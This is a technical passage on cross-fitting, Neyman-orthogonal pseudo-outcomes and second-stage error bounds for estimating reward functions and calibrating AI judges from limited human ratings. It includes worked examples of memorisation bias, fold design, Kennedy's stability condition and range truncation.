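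The variance of the influence function, divided by the sample size, is also the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples without further assumptions. Chen and colleagues compare methods for calibrating AI judges against this minimum. They find that a tuned version of prediction-powered inference reaches it with yes-or-no labels.

Estimating a reward function takes one more step, because the value of a curve at a single point generally has no influence function when V is continuous. The usual solution is to take the influence function of the curve's average, drop the constant, and regress what remains on V. Oprescu and colleagues build their pseudo-outcomes this way, as do Ge and Díaz.

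Canceling first-order error this way requires a target that changes smoothly with the nuisance functions. A maximum can fail this requirement because it has a kink where the best option changes. Kennedy's example is the average outcome if every patient gets whichever of two treatments is better for patients like them. That target has an influence function only under a further condition that limits how often the two treatments are nearly tied.

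## Fitting the first-stage models on held-out folds

The bias formulas above hold only if an item's own rating did not influence the model that predicts it. Cross-fitting ensures this. Without it, a flexible enough model can reduce the correction to zero.

### What each model learns from

| Model | Takes in | Returns | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat m$ | X, everything recorded about a response | expected human rating | rated responses |
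| $\hat e$ | X | probability that a person rates the response | all responses |
| $\hat m_S$ | AI signal A and human judgements $H_S$ | expected overall score | past papers with human reviews |
| $\hat q$ | A | expected squared prediction | past papers with human reviews |

Tan and colleagues give $\hat m_S$ structured inputs. For each of a paper's ten aspects, the AI signal is a score from 0 to 1 and a reason from a fixed list, coded as a short vector. The human signal, which a language model extracts from written reviews, has the same two parts and a marker for whether the reviewer considered the aspect relevant. Each subset S needs its own model, so evaluating all 120 subsets of three aspects with five folds would take 600 fits. For this reason, Tan and colleagues rank single aspects instead of evaluating whole subsets outside the linear case.

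The n in a convergence rate for $\hat m$ is the number of human ratings, so an ordinary regression of ratings on X does not improve if the developer generates another 90,000 responses and has the judge score them all.

The number of human ratings also limits the model of the labelling probability, even though every response has a label indicator and so contributes data. The bias of the average rating depends on the ratio $e/\hat e$, and therefore on the relative error of $\hat e$. If raters saw 80 of 800 similar responses, the estimated probability is 0.1, with a relative standard error of about 11%. If they saw 80 of 8,000, the estimate is 0.01, and its relative standard error is still about 11%.

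### How fast the first stage can learn

The table below repeats the typical rates that Tan and colleagues list for $\hat m_S$. Its last two columns follow from the formulas. The example errors are for 800 ratings, the number in four of the developer's five folds, with the unknown constants set to one.

| First-stage model | Error shrinks like | Faster than $n^{-1/4}$ if | Example error |
|---|---|---|---|
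| Linear, fixed number of features | $n^{-1/2}$ | always | 0.04 |
| Sparse linear, k of p features matter | $\sqrt{k\log p/n}$ | $k\log p$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$ | 0.18 (k = 5, p = 200) |
| Smooth function of d features, s derivatives | $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$ | $s > d/2$ | 0.26 (s = 2, d = 6) |
| Kernel method, regularity $\alpha$ | $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$ | $\alpha > 1/2$ | 0.11 ($\alpha$ = 1) |

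A kernel method predicts from an item's similarity to the training items, and $\alpha$ is larger when the true function is simpler in terms of that similarity. Each rate assumes that the true function belongs to the class in its row. If people's ratings depend nonlinearly on length, for example, the error of a linear model in length stops shrinking once it reaches the error of the best straight line.

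These rates are for the $L^4$ norm, the fourth root of the average fourth power of the error, because Tan and colleagues need to control the size of the squared error from one context to another. This norm gives heavy weight to rare large mistakes. A model that is off by 0.1 on 99% of papers and by 2 on the other 1% has a root-mean-square error of 0.22 but an $L^4$ error of 0.63.

Their list has no row for neural networks. According to Ahrens and colleagues, theorists have proved suitable convergence rates for random forests grown under special rules, and for some neural networks when the true function is smooth or composed of simpler functions. Many of these guarantees do not cover off-the-shelf software with default settings. For some tree methods, the prediction at a given point may not converge to the truth. If the function has many inputs and no simplifying structure, no known method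 reaches $n^{-1/4}$. A developer who fine-tunes a language model on 800 ratings therefore cannot look up the model's convergence rate.

Cross-fitting already holds out ratings, so the developer can use them to measure the first-stage model's error without fitting more models. The average squared error on these ratings equals the noise variance plus the average of $\delta^2$. This makes it a good way to rank models, but the developer can't work out the size of $\delta$ from it without also knowing the noise variance, for instance from several people's independent ratings of the same responses.

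Comparing first-stage learners on held-out data can matter a great deal. Ahrens and colleagues re-estimated how pay affects the time it takes to fill a task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, using 258,352 postings and twelve different first-stage learners. The estimated elasticities ranged from −3.9 to 2.1, and both extremes came from neural networks that explained under 2% of the held-out variation in the outcome. Three versions of boosted trees explained about 86% and gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06. An average of all twelve learners, weighted to minimise held-out error, gave −0.054 with a standard error of 0.020. Other networks might have done better, but nobody could have known from the theory which learner to trust here.

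### The algorithm

The five-fold procedure outlined earlier works the same way with any number of folds $K$. For each fold $I_j$, the analyst fits the models $\hat m^{(-j)}$, $\hat e^{(-j)}$ and so on using the items outside the fold, then applies them only to the rated items inside it.

Every step that uses the ratings, such as choosing features, tuning settings and deciding when to stop training, has to be part of the fitting for each fold. In the Mechanical Turk study, Ahrens and colleagues used a language model, DeBERTa, to turn each task's description into numerical features. They fine-tuned it separately for each fold and nuisance function. Fine-tuning it once on all the postings would have leaked the held-out outcomes into the features.

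When people have rated a simple random sample, only the rated items need folds. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses this design, and *CollabEval* (2026) describes it for evaluating AI models. With n rated and N unrated items, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{unrated}}\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K \hat m^{(-j)}(X_i) + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^K\sum_{i\in I_j}\left(Y_i-\hat m^{(-j)}(X_i)\right).$$

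An unrated item has no rating that could leak into training, so all K models can make predictions for it. But if the analyst must also estimate $\hat e$, the unrated items are part of that model's training data, so they need folds as well.

### A model that memorises its data

Suppose the analyst skips cross-fitting and the first stage reproduces every rating in its training data, so $\hat m(X_i) = Y_i$. For the squared prediction, the pseudo-outcome becomes

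$$2Y_i\hat m(X_i) - \hat m(X_i)^2 = 2Y_i^2 - Y_i^2 = Y_i^2.$$

The estimate's average is $E[Y^2] = E[m^2] + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid A,H_S)]$, which exceeds the target $E[m^2]$ by the noise variance. If Y is 1 or 0 and $m = 0.6$ everywhere, the estimate is 0.60 instead of 0.36, and more data will not lower it. The estimate also cannot rank subsets, because $E[Y^2]$ is the same for all of them.

When the target is the average rating, a first-stage model that memorises the ratings it was fitted on disables the correction, because every rated response then has a residual $Y_i - \hat m(X_i)$ of zero and only the plug-in estimate is left. Suppose again that people would accept 60 of 100 responses and have rated ten, but that the responses now differ in wording, so a model can recognise each one. If the model reproduces the ten ratings, six of which are acceptances, and predicts 0.8 for the other 90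 responses, the estimate is (6 + 72)/100 = 0.78 instead of 0.60. Knowing the true labelling probability would not help, because the residuals being weighted are all zero. Rodriguez, Lehmann and Diaz-Ordaz (2026), in *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial*, describe the milder form of this problem, in which in-sample residuals are too small to correct the bias.

Most models memorise their training data only partly. Suppose a model absorbs a share $\lambda$ of the noise in each training rating, so that its error on that rating is $\delta_i = \lambda\varepsilon_i$. Substituting this into the earlier expansion, $\hat\phi = \phi + 2\delta\varepsilon - \delta^2$, gives an excess of $(2\lambda-\lambda^2)\varepsilon^2$. A model that absorbs a tenth of the noise therefore overstates the reward, on average, by 19% of the noise variance. The term $2\delta\varepsilon$,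 which averages zero on held-out data, is a first-order error on the training data, and orthogonality does not remove it.

For an ordinary linear regression with $p$ coefficients, $n$ ratings and constant noise variance, the excess is $p/n$ times that variance. With 800 ratings, the excess is 2.5% of the noise variance for 20 coefficients, which an analyst might ignore, and 50% for 400 coefficients.

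In *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022) ran simulations that used one-nearest-neighbour regression in an orthogonal estimate of a treatment effect. This method predicts each item's outcome from the most similar training item, so on its own training data it returns the outcome it has memorised. Without cross-fitting, the estimate was off by 0.500 in every setting, from 50 observations to 1,000, and the 95% confidence intervals never contained the truth. With two folds, the bias was at most 0.017, but the intervals still contained the truth only 79% to 84% of the time, so cross-fitting did not fully make up for a poor first-stage learner.

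Less extreme learners can fail just as badly. Ahrens and colleagues simulated a treatment-effect estimate whose first stage had 200 candidate predictors, only six of them useful. With boosted trees and no cross-fitting, the bias was 0.37 and the intervals again never contained the true effect. With five-fold cross-fitting, the bias was −0.02 and coverage was 96%. The damage from leaving out cross-fitting depends on how closely the learner follows its training data. In another of their simulations, with random forests of limited depth, leaving it out lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 91.1%.

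### Doing without splitting

The early theory limited the complexity of nuisance functions to control overfitting, and these limits ruled out most machine learning. The difference between the sample mean and the population mean of $\hat\phi-\phi$ has to become negligible. If the analyst fits $\hat m$ on separate data, the sample mean averages independent terms of roughly the size of $\delta$, so the difference is about $\|\delta\|/\sqrt n$. With an error of 0.178 and 1,000 ratings, this is 0.006, compared with sampling noise of 0.032. The difference shrinks faster than the noise as long as $\hat m$ converges, however slowly.

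If the analyst reuses the data, $\hat m$ may be the function for which the sample and the population differ most. The older approach therefore bounds the difference for every function the learner could return. Classes of functions simple enough for such a bound are called Donsker classes. They include linear models with a fixed number of features and functions with more than $d/2$ bounded derivatives, the same smoothness the table requires for the $n^{-1/4}$ rate.

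Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern object that such bounds don't account for how the learning algorithm selects its function. They instead use leave-one-out stability, which measures how much a model's predictions change when one training item is replaced with a fresh one and the model is refitted. If the average change, both for the replaced item and for new ones, shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the analyst can use all the data in both stages, provided the usual orthogonality and $n^{-1/4}$ conditions also hold. This works because a stable model's prediction for an item is almost the prediction it would have made without that item. A model that memorises its training data is far from stable, because replacing an item changes the prediction for that item by the whole of its noise.

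Bagging, which averages many models fitted on random subsamples, can meet the condition if the subsamples are smaller than order $\sqrt n$. With 1,000 ratings and subsamples of 30, each rating affects about 3% of the models. Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern simulated bagged nearest neighbours with 50 observations and one control variable. Bias was almost the same with and without cross-fitting, but coverage was 92% without it and 87% with two folds, which halved an already small training set.

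However, small subsamples produce crude models. In samples of 50 observations with five controls, random forests without cross-fitting had a bias of 0.10 when trained on small subsamples and 0.02 when trained on much larger ones. The proof that bagged nearest neighbours reach the $n^{-1/4}$ rate covers only data with fewer than two effective dimensions. Stability is therefore a viable alternative to cross-fitting for small samples with few features, but it offers little to someone fine-tuning a language model.

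### Choosing and combining the folds

Foster and Syrgkanis analyse a single split, which would divide 1,000 ratings into 500 to train $\hat m$ and 500 to correct it. Five-fold cross-fitting trains each model on 800 ratings and uses all 1,000 for the correction, so the correction's standard error is about 30% smaller if the models are equally good. Narita, Yasui and Yata (2021) choose cross-fitting for the same reason in *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems*, where they estimate from old logs how a new recommendation rule would perform.

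Standard theory allows any fixed number of folds. More folds give each model more training data and fewer unfamiliar items to extrapolate to, but they require fitting more models. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), a version of the paper by Chernozhukov and colleagues, reports that in one application every method had smaller standard errors with five folds than with two, but warns that this is not a general rule. Ahrens and colleagues find five or ten folds adequate in many settings and suggest more when the sample is very small.

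*Debiased Machine Learning with Many Cross-Fitting Folds* (2024) distinguishes two ways to combine the folds, DML1 and DML2. DML1 estimates the target within each fold and averages the results, while DML2 pools the folds and estimates the target once. The two give identical answers for a plain average with folds of equal size, but can differ for a regression on V. Pooling is safer when a fold is small, because a regression on few items may be unstable or impossible.

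Randomly dividing the data into folds adds some noise to the estimate. *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023) treats this randomness as a general problem of methods that split data, including cross-fitting. In a study of hospital admission and medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues estimated one effect from 404 observations with five different random splits. The estimates ranged from 3,204 to 3,486 dollars, a spread of about 30% of the standard error. This variation would not change the conclusion, but it might with an even smaller sample, and an analyst could be tempted to report the split with the most convenient result.

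Their remedy is to repeat the whole procedure and report the median estimate, with the standard error

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_r\left\{\mathrm{se}_r^2 + (\hat\theta_r-\hat\theta_{\text{median}})^2\right\}},$$

where r numbers the repetitions. Here the median was 3,280 and the standard error 942. They know of no formal argument for the median over the mean. If the estimates differ widely between splits, the analyst should suspect unstable first-stage models or too little data.

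### When the second stage makes choices

An analyst who uses the estimated reward function to make choices for the same items needs more than one level of folds. Tan and colleagues need this because their rule chooses aspects for each training paper, and a prediction model then learns from the chosen judgements.

With one level of cross-fitting, a paper's own score influences the rule that chooses its aspects. For a paper in fold 1, the analyst fits the reward function on the pseudo-outcomes of folds 2 to 5. But the first-stage model behind fold 2's pseudo-outcomes was trained on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5, which include that paper.

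Tan and colleagues use nested five-fold cross-fitting. For each outer fold, they run a complete five-fold cross-fit on the papers in the other four, regress the resulting pseudo-outcomes on the AI signal, and apply the fitted reward function to the outer fold. This takes 25 first-stage fits per aspect instead of five, and each fit uses only 64% of the training papers instead of 80%. Their linear rules need only one level of folds because they compute the reward directly from covariances in the training folds, with no second regression. An analyst who only wants a reward function for future papers doesn't need the outer folds either.

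### Practical traps

Assigning folds at random can leave a model with no rated examples of some type of request it has to predict. If people rated only three responses to a type, there is a 1 in 25 chance that all three land in the same fold when there are five folds. The model that predicts for that fold is trained on the other four, so it has no ratings for that type. With 50 such types, this will happen to about two of them on average. Rodriguez and colleagues stratify their folds by whether a person was in the trial that measured outcomes, so that each fold has a similar proportion of trial participants. A developer can stratify in the same way by the label indicator and, where there are enough ratings, by request type.

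Ratings that share a source cause a different problem. Suppose one rater judges all five responses to a prompt, and the rater's leniency $u$ shifts all five ratings. A flexible model can identify the prompt and estimate $u$ from the ratings in the training folds. For the held-out response, the prediction is then $m+u$ and the rating is $m+u$ plus noise, so $2Y\hat m-\hat m^2$ averages $m^2+\mathrm{Var}(u)$. This brings back part of the memorising bias, even though every prediction is formally held out. The usual remedy is to keep related items in one fold. In the Mechanical Turk study, Ahrens and colleagues assigned whole recruiters to folds and allowed for the same grouping in the standard errors.

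Grouping is harder when each rater sees many prompts and each prompt has many raters. The analyst can divide the raters and the prompts into five groups each, hold out one combination of rater group and prompt group at a time, and train only on ratings from the other rater groups and the other prompt groups. This leaves 16/25 of the data for training if the ratings are evenly spread. *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (2026) studies ways to avoid splitting such data.

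How much grouping matters depends on what is being estimated. *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (2026) warns that some arguments about splitting data for cross-validation, which measures prediction error, do not apply to causal estimation, where the folds mainly remove overfitting bias. For an average rating, leniency that averages to zero across raters adds noise but no bias. The corrected reward of a subset, however, measures prediction error (it is a constant minus a held-out squared error), so the leak inflates it directly.

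An AI judge needs no cross-fitting if the developer fixed its weights and prompt before collecting the ratings and the ratings were not in its training data, because its scores then cannot contain the ratings' noise. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* notes that ordinary prediction-powered inference relies on such a pre-trained model. Cross-fitting is needed if the developer tunes the prompt on these ratings, includes rated responses in the prompt as examples, or fine-tunes the judge on the ratings. A regression that converts the judge's scores into predicted ratings also learns from the ratings, but if it has only a slope and an intercept and is fitted to 1,000 ratings, it absorbs only about 0.2% of the noise variance.

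## The second-stage regression and its error bound

Once every paper has a pseudo-outcome from a model that was not trained on that paper's score, the analyst regresses the pseudo-outcomes on $V$. This regression would have some error even if the pseudo-outcomes used the true $m$, because they are noisy and limited in number. First-stage error adds to this, and Tan and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two contributions. For one fixed subset of human judgements, their reward function is $R(v) = E[m^2 \mid V = v]$.

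### From the pseudo-outcome to the bound

The proof assumes that the $L^4$ norm of the first-stage error, $\|\delta\|_4 = (E[\delta^4])^{1/4}$, is of order $r_m$. It also assumes that the second-stage method, given N independent pairs of V and some outcome, estimates the conditional mean of that outcome with a root-mean-square error of order $r_g$.

The argument starts from the earlier expansion,

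$$\hat\phi = \phi + 2\delta\varepsilon - \delta^2,$$

in which cross-fitting gives the middle term, the one with the noise $\varepsilon$, a mean of zero in every context. This leaves

$$E[\hat\phi \mid V=v] = R(v) - b(v), \qquad b(v) = E[\delta^2 \mid V=v].$$

So the second stage is really estimating the slightly lower curve $R-b$. Its total error splits accordingly:

$$\hat R - R = \{\hat R - (R-b)\} - b.$$

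The part in braces is an ordinary regression error, of order $r_g$ by the second assumption. For the other part, Tan and colleagues use the fact that the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares (a case of Jensen's inequality). This gives $b(V)^2 \le E[\delta^4 \mid V]$. Averaging over contexts and taking the square root gives

$$\|b\|_2 \le (E[\delta^4])^{1/2} = \|\delta\|_4^2,$$

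which is of order $r_m^2$. Adding the two parts gives the result for a reward that varies with the context:

$$\|\hat R - R\|_2 = O(r_g + r_m^2).$$

When the reward is a single number, the analyst averages the pseudo-outcomes instead of fitting a curve, and the error is of order $N^{-1/2} + r_m^2$.

The rate $r_g$ depends on how complicated $R$ is, and $R$ may be much simpler than $m$. *Towards Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) illustrates the gain with a simulated example in which the outcome follows the same jagged curve with and without treatment, so the true treatment effect is zero everywhere. The plug-in estimator fits a curve to each group and subtracts one from the other. Because treated people are scarce on one side of the curve and untreated people on the other, the two fitted curves have errors in different places, and subtracting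 them gives a wiggly effect where none exists. Regressing a doubly robust pseudo-outcome on the same feature gave a nearly flat line. Over 500 simulations, the squared bias of this second method was about a hundredth of the plug-in estimator's.

The gain shrinks when the context is rich. Tan and colleagues warn that if R varies with V and the sample is small, $r_g$ can dominate the bound, and improving the first stage will then not help much.

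### Why a function needs control of the fourth moment

For a single number, the bias is $E[\delta^2]$, the ordinary mean squared error of $\hat m$. Its root-mean-square error therefore determines how fast the bias shrinks. (Tan and colleagues assume an $L^4$ rate for both cases. For the single number, it would be enough for the mean square to shrink at that rate while the pseudo-outcomes keep a finite variance, which they do when scores and predictions lie on a bounded scale.)

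When the target is a function, the bias is also a function, $b(v)$, and measuring its size over contexts involves squaring it. Since $b(v)$ contains $\delta^2$, the square contains $\delta^4$.

The model described earlier is off by 0.1 on 99% of papers and by 2 on the other 1%. If the reward is estimated as a single number, it is too low by $0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 4$, or about 0.05. The bias of an estimated reward function depends on where the bad 1% lie. If they are spread evenly over the contexts, the reward is too low by 0.05 in every context, and the root-mean-square bias is also 0.05. If they make up a single context (papers on some unusual topic, say), the bias is 4 there and 0.01 elsewhere, so the root-mean-square bias is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 16 + 0.99 \times 0.0001}$, or about 0.40. This expression equals $\|\delta\|_4^2$. The bound of Tan and colleagues therefore allows for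 the worst arrangement of the errors, and an analyst whose held-out errors look similar in every context can expect a smaller error than the bound gives.

### The general theorems, with and without curvature

Foster and Syrgkanis treat any loss $L(f, g)$, where f is the target function and g stands for the nuisance functions, with true value $g_0$. Let $f^*$ be the best function in the class that the analyst is willing to consider. Their first theorem makes four assumptions:

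- The loss is Neyman orthogonal at $f^*$.
- With the true nuisance functions, no small step from $f^*$ towards another candidate lowers the loss. This holds if the class is convex.
- The loss is strongly convex in the predictions, with curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction.
- The loss is smooth, so that what remains of the effect of g on its slope at $f^*$ is at most a constant $\beta$ times $\|f-f^*\|\,\|g-g_0\|^2$.

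Write $\Delta$ for the excess loss of the second stage with the fitted nuisance functions plugged in. With high probability, leaving out a slack term in the curvature condition that is zero for squared loss,

$$\|\hat f - f^*\|^2 \le \frac{4}{\lambda}\,\Delta + \frac{\beta^2}{\lambda^2}\,\|\hat g - g_0\|^4.$$

The fourth power comes from a short calculation. Let $h = \hat f - f^*$ and $s = \|\hat g - g_0\|$. With the true nuisance functions, the slope of the loss in the direction h is at least zero. With the fitted ones, orthogonality and smoothness keep it above $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|h\|s^2$. Strong convexity then gives

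$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|h\|^2 \le \Delta + \frac{\beta}{2}\|h\|s^2 \le \Delta + \frac{\lambda}{4}\|h\|^2 + \frac{\beta^2}{4\lambda}s^4,$$

and moving the $\|h\|^2$ term to the left gives the theorem. The loss is like a bowl that the nuisance error tilts by an amount of order $s^2$. In a curved bowl, the lowest point moves by a distance of order $s^2$, so the squared distance is of order $s^4$.

This agrees with the bound of Tan and colleagues, which bounds the error rather than its square. If $\|\delta\|_4$ is 0.2, their bound on the bias is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and its square is $0.0016 = 0.2^4$. For squared loss and the pseudo-outcome $2Ym - m^2$, the curvature is $\lambda = 2$ and the smoothness constant is $\beta = 4$, so the nuisance term in the general theorem is $4\|\delta\|_4^4$. Its square root is $2\|\delta\|_4^2$, twice what the direct proof gives, because the theorem is more general.

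Some losses have no curvature at all. If the analyst wants a rule for choosing between options, the loss is the reward that a wrong choice gives up, and it is linear in the choice. Foster and Syrgkanis's second theorem covers this case. It drops strong convexity and asks for orthogonality at every candidate function near the class and not only at $f^*$, along with a smoothness condition (again with a constant $\beta$). The bound is then on the excess loss:

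$$L(\hat f, g_0) - L(f^*, g_0) \le \Delta + \beta\,\|\hat g - g_0\|^2.$$

An error bound that scales with the second power of the first-stage error is the right size here. In the earlier example with two subsets of judgements, the true rewards were 0.36 and 0.34, but first-stage models with mean squared errors of 0.04 and 0.01 reversed their order. Choosing the wrong subset lowers the true reward by 0.02. That loss is about as large as the mean squared errors, and far larger than the fourth power of the first-stage error, which is 0.04 squared, or 0.0016. The loss can be this large because tilting a flat surface slightly can move its lowest point from one end to the other.

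The second theorem is weaker than the first, but by less than it seems, because choosing is harder even when the nuisance functions are known. With a fixed number of parameters, the excess loss typically shrinks like $1/n$ when the loss has curvature and like $n^{-1/2}$ when it doesn't. A first-stage error that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ is small enough to preserve both rates, since its fourth power shrinks like $1/n$ and its square like $n^{-1/2}$.

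The fourth-power dependence on nuisance error also does not require strong convexity everywhere. Logistic regression does not satisfy that condition, because its loss flattens out as the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. Liu, Cinelli and Harchaoui (2022), in *Orthogonal Statistical Learning with Self-Concordant Loss*, need curvature only near the best parameters, plus a condition that keeps the curvature from changing too abruptly. They recover the fourth power for targets with a finite number of parameters, and that number may grow roughly as fast as $\sqrt n$. They also show that if the curvature remains but orthogonality fails, the excess loss depends on the square of the nuisance error instead of its fourth power.

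### Pseudo-outcomes from different folds share training data

One step in Tan and colleagues' proof needs care because their second assumption is about independent pairs, but they pool the pseudo-outcomes from all folds into one regression, and pseudo-outcomes from different folds aren't independent. With five folds, unusually generous scores in fold 1 raise the predictions of the model used for fold 2, so fold 2's pseudo-outcomes depend on fold 1's scores. Fold 1's pseudo-outcomes depend on fold 2's scores in the same way.

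Treating a fold's model as fixed removes the problem within that fold. But treating all five models as fixed at once also reveals information about every paper's score, because each paper is in the training data for four of them.

The repair is easy when the estimate is a single number. Given the model used for a fold, that fold's average is within order $N^{-1/2}$ of what it should be. The overall estimate is the mean of five such averages, so its error has the same order and the theorem still holds. A regression doesn't generally decompose like this. For example, a neural network trained on the pooled data isn't the average of five networks trained on one fold each.

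The analyst can ensure this by fitting the second stage separately within each fold and averaging the five fitted functions, as Kennedy's algorithm does with two halves. Each regression then uses only a fifth of the pseudo-outcomes. The error bound for each regression is therefore about 1.5 times as large if $r_g$ shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$, and about 2.2 times as large if it shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$. Averaging removes some of the extra noise, but not the error from smoothing too heavily, which all five regressions may share.

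Many analysts prefer to pool the data, as Rodriguez and colleagues do. Their bound includes the second stage's error under the fitted models as a separate term. To show that this term is close to its value under the true models, one needs to know something about the regression method.

### Kennedy's stability condition

Kennedy's condition compares two regressions by the same method. The feasible one uses $\hat\phi$ and the oracle one uses the true $\phi$. Writing $\hat E_n\{\cdot \mid v\}$ for the method's fitted value at v, Kennedy calls the method stable at v if

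$$\frac{\hat E_n\{\hat\phi \mid v\} - \hat E_n\{\phi \mid v\} + \hat E_n\{b \mid v\}}{\text{root-mean-square error of the oracle regression at } v} \longrightarrow 0$$

in probability whenever $\hat\phi$ converges to $\phi$, at any speed. (The plus sign is there because the bias of $\hat\phi$ is $-b$ in the present example.) Kennedy assumes that the analyst fits $\hat\phi$ on a separate sample. For a stable method, replacing $\phi$ with $\hat\phi$ changes the estimate only by a smoothed version of the bias, plus something negligible next to the error that the oracle would make anyway. If the smoothed bias is negligible too, the estimate behaves just like the oracle's.

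Kennedy's decomposition also closes a smaller gap in the proof by Tan and colleagues. That proof requires the second stage to estimate $R-b$ as well as it would estimate $R$, but the shape of $b$ depends on the first stage's errors and can be jagged. If $R$ is linear and the analyst fits a straight line, the fit cannot converge to $R-b$ when $b$ is curved. In Kennedy's decomposition, the regression only has to smooth $b$, and for many methods the smoothed version is no larger than $b$ itself.

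Kennedy proves that linear smoothers are stable, provided that the true pseudo-outcomes contain some noise. A linear smoother predicts with a weighted sum of outcomes, $\sum_i w_i(v)\hat\phi_i$, whose weights depend on the contexts and not on the outcomes. Linear regression, local polynomials, nearest neighbours, smoothing splines and kernel ridge regression are all linear smoothers. They are stable because $\hat\phi - \phi + b$ averages zero in each context, so the weighted sum shrinks it as it shrinks ordinary noise.

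Suppose a paper's outcome is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, with $m=0.6$ and $\hat m = 0.8$, and the second stage averages the 100 nearest papers. With the true $m$, the noise in this average has a standard deviation of 0.059. With $\hat m$, the standard deviation is 0.078 and the average is also 0.04 too low. If the first-stage error falls to a tenth, so that $\hat m = 0.62$, the standard deviation falls to 0.061 and the bias to 0.0004. The extra noise is first-order in $\delta$, but it only has to become small compared with the 0.059 that is present even with the true $m$.

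Pooling is also harmless with linear smoothers. Their weights don't depend on the outcomes, so the pooled estimate splits exactly into one sum per fold. For each fold, with its model held fixed, the extra terms in the sum are independent and have mean zero, and there are only five sums to add.

Lasso regression, boosted trees, neural networks and ordinary random forests are not linear smoothers, because the outcomes help determine which features or splits they use. Kennedy suspects that other methods are stable too but doesn't prove it. For forests, *A doubly robust learner for regression and inference with right-censored outcomes* (2024) describes a solution that splits the data once more. The analyst grows the forest on one part and uses it only to decide which items count as similar, then runs a local linear regression with those similarities on the other part. Otherwise the analyst has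 to assume stability. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* does this for cross-fitted pseudo-outcomes, and requires the oracle and feasible regressions to share the same tuning rule and splits. It notes that the stability condition is separate from Neyman orthogonality, which makes the bias small but doesn't ensure, as stability does, that the regression adds little other error.

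When the pseudo-outcome itself contains an intermediate regression, as $q$ did for papers with missing factors, the data need another split for the same reason. One estimator in *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability* (2026) uses three independent samples, one each for the nuisance functions, an intermediate regression and the second stage.

Kennedy's condition concerns the error at one value of V, whereas Tan and colleagues measure error averaged over contexts. *Intervention effects based on potential benefit* (2024) reviews Rambachan and colleagues' version of stability for the averaged error, which any linear smoother also satisfies. The pointwise version is more useful for confidence intervals because, if the feasible estimate is equivalent to the oracle's at v, the analyst can treat the pseudo-outcomes as ordinary data and use the regression method's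 usual interval. Foster and Syrgkanis's theorems bound the error only up to a constant factor, which isn't enough for an interval.

The two approaches also differ in how they treat several nuisance functions. For the average rating, the bias is $\delta(1-e/\hat e)$, and Kennedy's bound keeps this product. Foster and Syrgkanis's general bound sums the fourth-moment errors of all the nuisance functions. Suppose $\hat m$ is off by 0.3 and $\hat e$ by 2%. The product is about 0.006, while the square of the larger error is 0.09. Keeping products makes no difference for $2Ym - m^2$ because it has only one nuisance function.

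### Estimates outside the possible range

A second stage that averages few pseudo-outcomes can estimate an acceptance rate below 0 or above 1, which is impossible. In the earlier example with ratings of 1 or 0, the pseudo-outcome was 0.8 for unrated responses, 2.4 for accepted ones and −5.6 for rejected ones. If the second stage averages the 20 nearest responses, and people rated three of them and accepted all three, the estimated acceptance rate is $0.8 + 3 \times 1.6/20 = 1.04$. With the labelling and acceptance rates of that example, an average of 20 responses falls outside this range about 9% of the time.

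van der Laan, Carone and Luedtke (2024), in *Combining T-learning and DR-learning*, describe the same trouble with treatment effects. When the outcome is 1 or 0, the effect must lie between −1 and 1, but the doubly robust method can return values outside that interval, and its estimates are especially erratic with local methods that average few observations.

The squared-prediction pseudo-outcome is better behaved because nothing in it is divided by a probability. It can still be too low. If a reviewer gives 3 out of 10 and the model predicted 7, it equals $2 \times 3 \times 7 - 49 = -7$, although the square of an expected score on that scale is at least 1. It can't be too high, because it never exceeds the squared score. (When several subsets compete, most of the noise may be common to all of them, and Tan and colleagues subtract the average across subsets first.)

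The simplest remedy is to truncate the final estimate to the possible range. This never makes the estimate worse, because the truth lies inside the range. Truncating the pseudo-outcomes before the regression, however, is a mistake. In the example, 2.4 would become 1 and −5.6 would become 0, raising the average from 0.64 to $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.06 = 0.78$. The plug-in estimate is 0.80 and the truth is 0.60, so truncation would undo almost the whole correction.

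Analysts also set a floor on the estimated labelling probability, which limits the largest weights but introduces some first-order bias. If the true probability is 0.01 and the floor is 0.05, the factor $1 - e/\hat e$ is 0.8, so four fifths of the plug-in's bias remains for those responses.

Another option is to give less weight in the second stage to items with extreme probabilities. The R-learner, a related method for treatment effects, does this implicitly. As van der Laan and colleagues note, the weights favour some regions of the data over others, which may not match what the analyst cares about. For missing ratings the effect can be worse, because the target may use fewer features than the labelling did. Take the developer who sent raters 2% of the high-scoring responses and 18% of the low-scoring ones, with true means of 8 and 4. Weighting each pseudo-outcome by its labelling probability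 gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 0.18 \times 4}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.18} = 4.4,$$

which is the biased mean that the correction was supposed to fix. Weights that depend only on V avoid this.

A third possibility is to build the range into the loss, for example by fitting a logistic curve. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the orthogonal versions of such losses can be non-convex for treatment effects and risk ratios. They amount to logistic regressions with negative weights on some items, which much of the standard software for random forests and boosted trees does not accept.

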